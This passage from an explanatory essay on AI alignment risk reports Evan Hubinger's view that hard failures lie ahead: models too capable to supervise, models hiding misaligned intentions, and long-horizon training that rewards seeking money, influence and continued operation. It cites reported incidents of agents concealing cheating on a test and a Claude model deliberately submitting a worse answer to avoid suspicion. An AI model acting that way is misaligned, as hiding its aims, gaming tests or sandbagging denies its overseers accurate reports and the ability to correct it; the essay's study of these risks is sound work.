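One hard case is supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. The supervisors would no longer be able to judge whether a correction had worked, like the people in Christiano's 2021 story. In late 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reading the records, though these were sometimes very long.

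Another kind of failure is well-hidden misalignment. The misaligned models that researchers have caught wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning and gave themselves away in staged tests. More capable models should be better at hiding their intentions, and training would have less effect on a model that behaved well only to protect its aims.

Hubinger worries most about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any such goal, so this training could reward a model for seeking them. Companies had done little such training when Hubinger wrote, but it would be very profitable.

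If Hubinger is right, companies would probably have fixed the easy failures whether or not they could fix the hard ones, so the record of corrected failures is weak evidence about what comes next. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode".

An optimist can reply that "the hard part is still to come" is another claim that no success could refute, since any problem that gets solved can then be called easy. Hubinger has a fairly good defence. In early 2024 Hubinger named three ways training might produce misaligned models and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. One was that training a model to predict huge amounts of text would by itself make it misaligned. Hubinger put this at 5 to 10 percent, and lowered it to 1 to 5 percent after models had grown much larger without becoming misaligned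 in this way. Hubinger initially put the danger from long-running goals at 20 to 25 percent, and had seen no good test of it.

Some of the hard cases may have started to arrive since then. During the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on a test, and a Claude model has deliberately handed in a worse answer to avoid suspicion. People caught both, so developers can still learn from them, but both are closer to what Hubinger feared than anything in the record of 2025.

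Learning how to fix a failure does not guarantee that companies will fix it. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook, has said that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try, and that international cooperation and heavy spending on safety could bring it down to 7 percent. Even if both are right that the technical problem is solvable, the tolerance view could still be true.
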